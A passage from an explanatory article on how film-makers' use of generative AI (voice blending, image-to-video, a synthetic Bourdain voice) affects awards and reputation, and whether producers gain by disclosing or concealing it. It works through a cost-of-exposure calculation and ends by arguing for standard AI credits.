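The same software company, Respeecher, also worked on "Emilia Pérez", a musical about a cartel leader. GZERO Media's *An Oscar for AI-enhanced films?* noted that the musical led that year's nominations with 13. Respeecher's software blended the singing voice of the film's star, Karla Sofía Gascón, with another singer's, which helped extend her range. The film won two Oscars, but by then reporters had found offensive social media posts Gascón had written years earlier, which caused a much bigger scandal than the software. This makes it hard to tell whether the AI contributed to the film's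 disappointing night.

ScreenHub says that "Everything Everywhere All at Once" (2022), which won seven Oscars, including Best Picture, also "quietly used" generative AI. That description is a little misleading. One of the film's effects artists used a tool from the AI company Runway to cut objects out of their backgrounds, which saves tedious work but doesn't invent a picture as an image-to-video model does. The film's success shows that using this kind of software needn't hurt a film with voters, but it isn't evidence of how they will feel about AI inventing a movement by Margaret Thatcher in Boyle's film.

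Film-makers have fared worse when AI-generated images were a large or conspicuous part of the work. In 2026, The A.V. Club panned Steven Soderbergh's "John Lennon: The Last Interview" in a review titled *Ruin a Beatles documentary with AI?* Soderbergh had been publicly optimistic about generated images. Like "Ink", his film adds them to the story of a real, famous person, but they are harder to justify in a documentary.

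The article also shows that directors are divided. At Cannes in 2026, Guillermo del Toro told a cheering audience "Fuck AI!" A day later Peter Jackson, who directed "The Lord of the Rings", called AI another tool, provided film-makers have the right permissions. Boyle's position is close to Jackson's. Academy voters include many directors, so there's no reason to expect all voters to react the same way.

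Darren Aronofsky's projects suggest that openness isn't enough to win over critics of AI. Before the Revolutionary War series that drew complaints in January 2026, he produced "Ancestra" (2025), a short film by Eliza McNitt that combined live action with footage from Google's video model Veo. The film-makers publicised the partnership with Google and didn't hide the AI. McNitt trained the models on her own baby pictures and on photographs taken by her late father. Silvi Vann-Wall still called such work exploitation in the ScreenHub article, because the underlying model might have been trained on other people's copyrighted images and because the work threatened jobs.

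It makes sense that disclosure didn't satisfy Vann-Wall. It answers the complaint that a film deceived its audience, but does nothing for an artist whose work helped train the model. People who object to the training will, if anything, find the film easier to criticise after a frank disclosure.

These films suggest that a small amount of AI rarely turns people against a film they otherwise like, while a film built around AI attracts much more hostility. The evidence is thin, though. The cases are famous partly because the films were successful, and a weak film that lost its few remaining viewers over AI would get less attention. There are also no AI-free versions of these films to compare them with.

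### Does it pay to keep quiet?

If admitting to AI loses a film some goodwill and staying silent doesn't, producers have a reason to stay silent, which is what worried Piwoński about the reaction to Boyle. The Ankler, a Hollywood newsletter, argued before the 2026 Oscars that this was already happening to some extent. It named "One Battle After Another" and "Sinners" as the favourites for Best Picture and described both as products of an industry in which AI is "part of the air", whether or not anyone mentions it. This argument is about Hollywood in general and isn't evidence that either film used generated footage or hid it.

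The Academy's rules do little to change the incentive, since producers have to explain their use of AI only if it asks. But silence has a price too, because somebody may find out. A producer thinking only about reputation would compare the cost of disclosure with the cost of exposure multiplied by the chance of being exposed:

stay silent if p × E < D

If a film would suffer three times as much damage from someone else revealing its use of AI as from the filmmakers disclosing it, staying silent is the better choice only when the chance of exposure is below one in three.

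There is some evidence that being exposed for using AI does more damage than admitting it. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments, with more than 5,000 participants, on how people react to learning that someone used AI at work. Disclosure reduced trust in every kind of worker tested, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by about 20 percent. But trust fell further when a third party revealed the AI use than when the person admitted it.

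Film-makers have reason to worry about admitting to AI, since people in those experiments who disclosed it were trusted less, but those who were caught hiding it were trusted even less. The experiments measured trust in professionals, though, and a cinema audience has a looser relationship with a director than a client has with a designer, so viewers can distrust Boyle and still enjoy his film.

"Roadrunner" (2021), a documentary about the late chef and broadcaster Anthony Bourdain, is an example of what can happen when a film's undisclosed use of AI becomes known. Its director, Morgan Neville, used software to imitate Bourdain's voice reading a few lines that Bourdain had written. Neville didn't identify the artificial lines in the film. When he discussed the voice in interviews as the film opened, people argued about whether he had deceived his audience. Neville said he had checked with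 Bourdain's widow, but she publicly denied having approved it.

The argument damaged the reputation of "Roadrunner", and it's still one of the things people remember about the film. Yet the film took about $5 million in American cinemas, a good result for a documentary. So even in a documentary, which audiences expect to be truthful, late disclosure didn't lead to commercial failure.

The chance that undisclosed AI will be exposed depends on the shot. Concealing AI is risky when it creates a famous face, as the early review that spotted the AI Thatcher showed, and much safer when it creates mice. Unfortunately, this gives producers the strongest incentive to conceal the AI that works best, including convincing footage that could mislead people.

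Even with good software, the use of AI can still come out because the people who made the shot know about it. If 20 people on a production know, and each independently has a 2 percent chance of mentioning it publicly, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 percent. The information about "The Brutalist" came from the film's own editor, who was discussing his work with a technology site and wasn't trying to expose anyone.

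However, the known cases of concealed AI use are only those that viewers or journalists caught. Nobody knows how many others went undetected, so famous examples make concealment look riskier than it is. Silence can also invite suspicion of productions that deny using AI at all, as the makers of "What Jennifer Did" found.

The EU's fines and BAFTA's power to revoke entries now also give producers a reason to disclose AI use, but neither does much to stop a producer from leaving AI-generated mice unmentioned.

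Even considering only his own interests, Boyle seems better off having admitted to using AI in "Ink" than hiding it, given the early review and his warning in Venice. The only recorded consequences of his answer are some unfriendly articles and an awkward few minutes in Toronto.

A director who was animating a less recognisable face, and had no such warning on record, might reasonably decide not to disclose the use of AI. Critics could discourage this by being noticeably harder on film-makers who hide AI than on those who admit it. A standard credit would help too. Films already list the songs they use, and audiences don't treat that as an admission of wrongdoing. If every production also had to list its AI-generated shots, a credit like the one reported in "Ink" would no longer single out the film-makers who had been honest.
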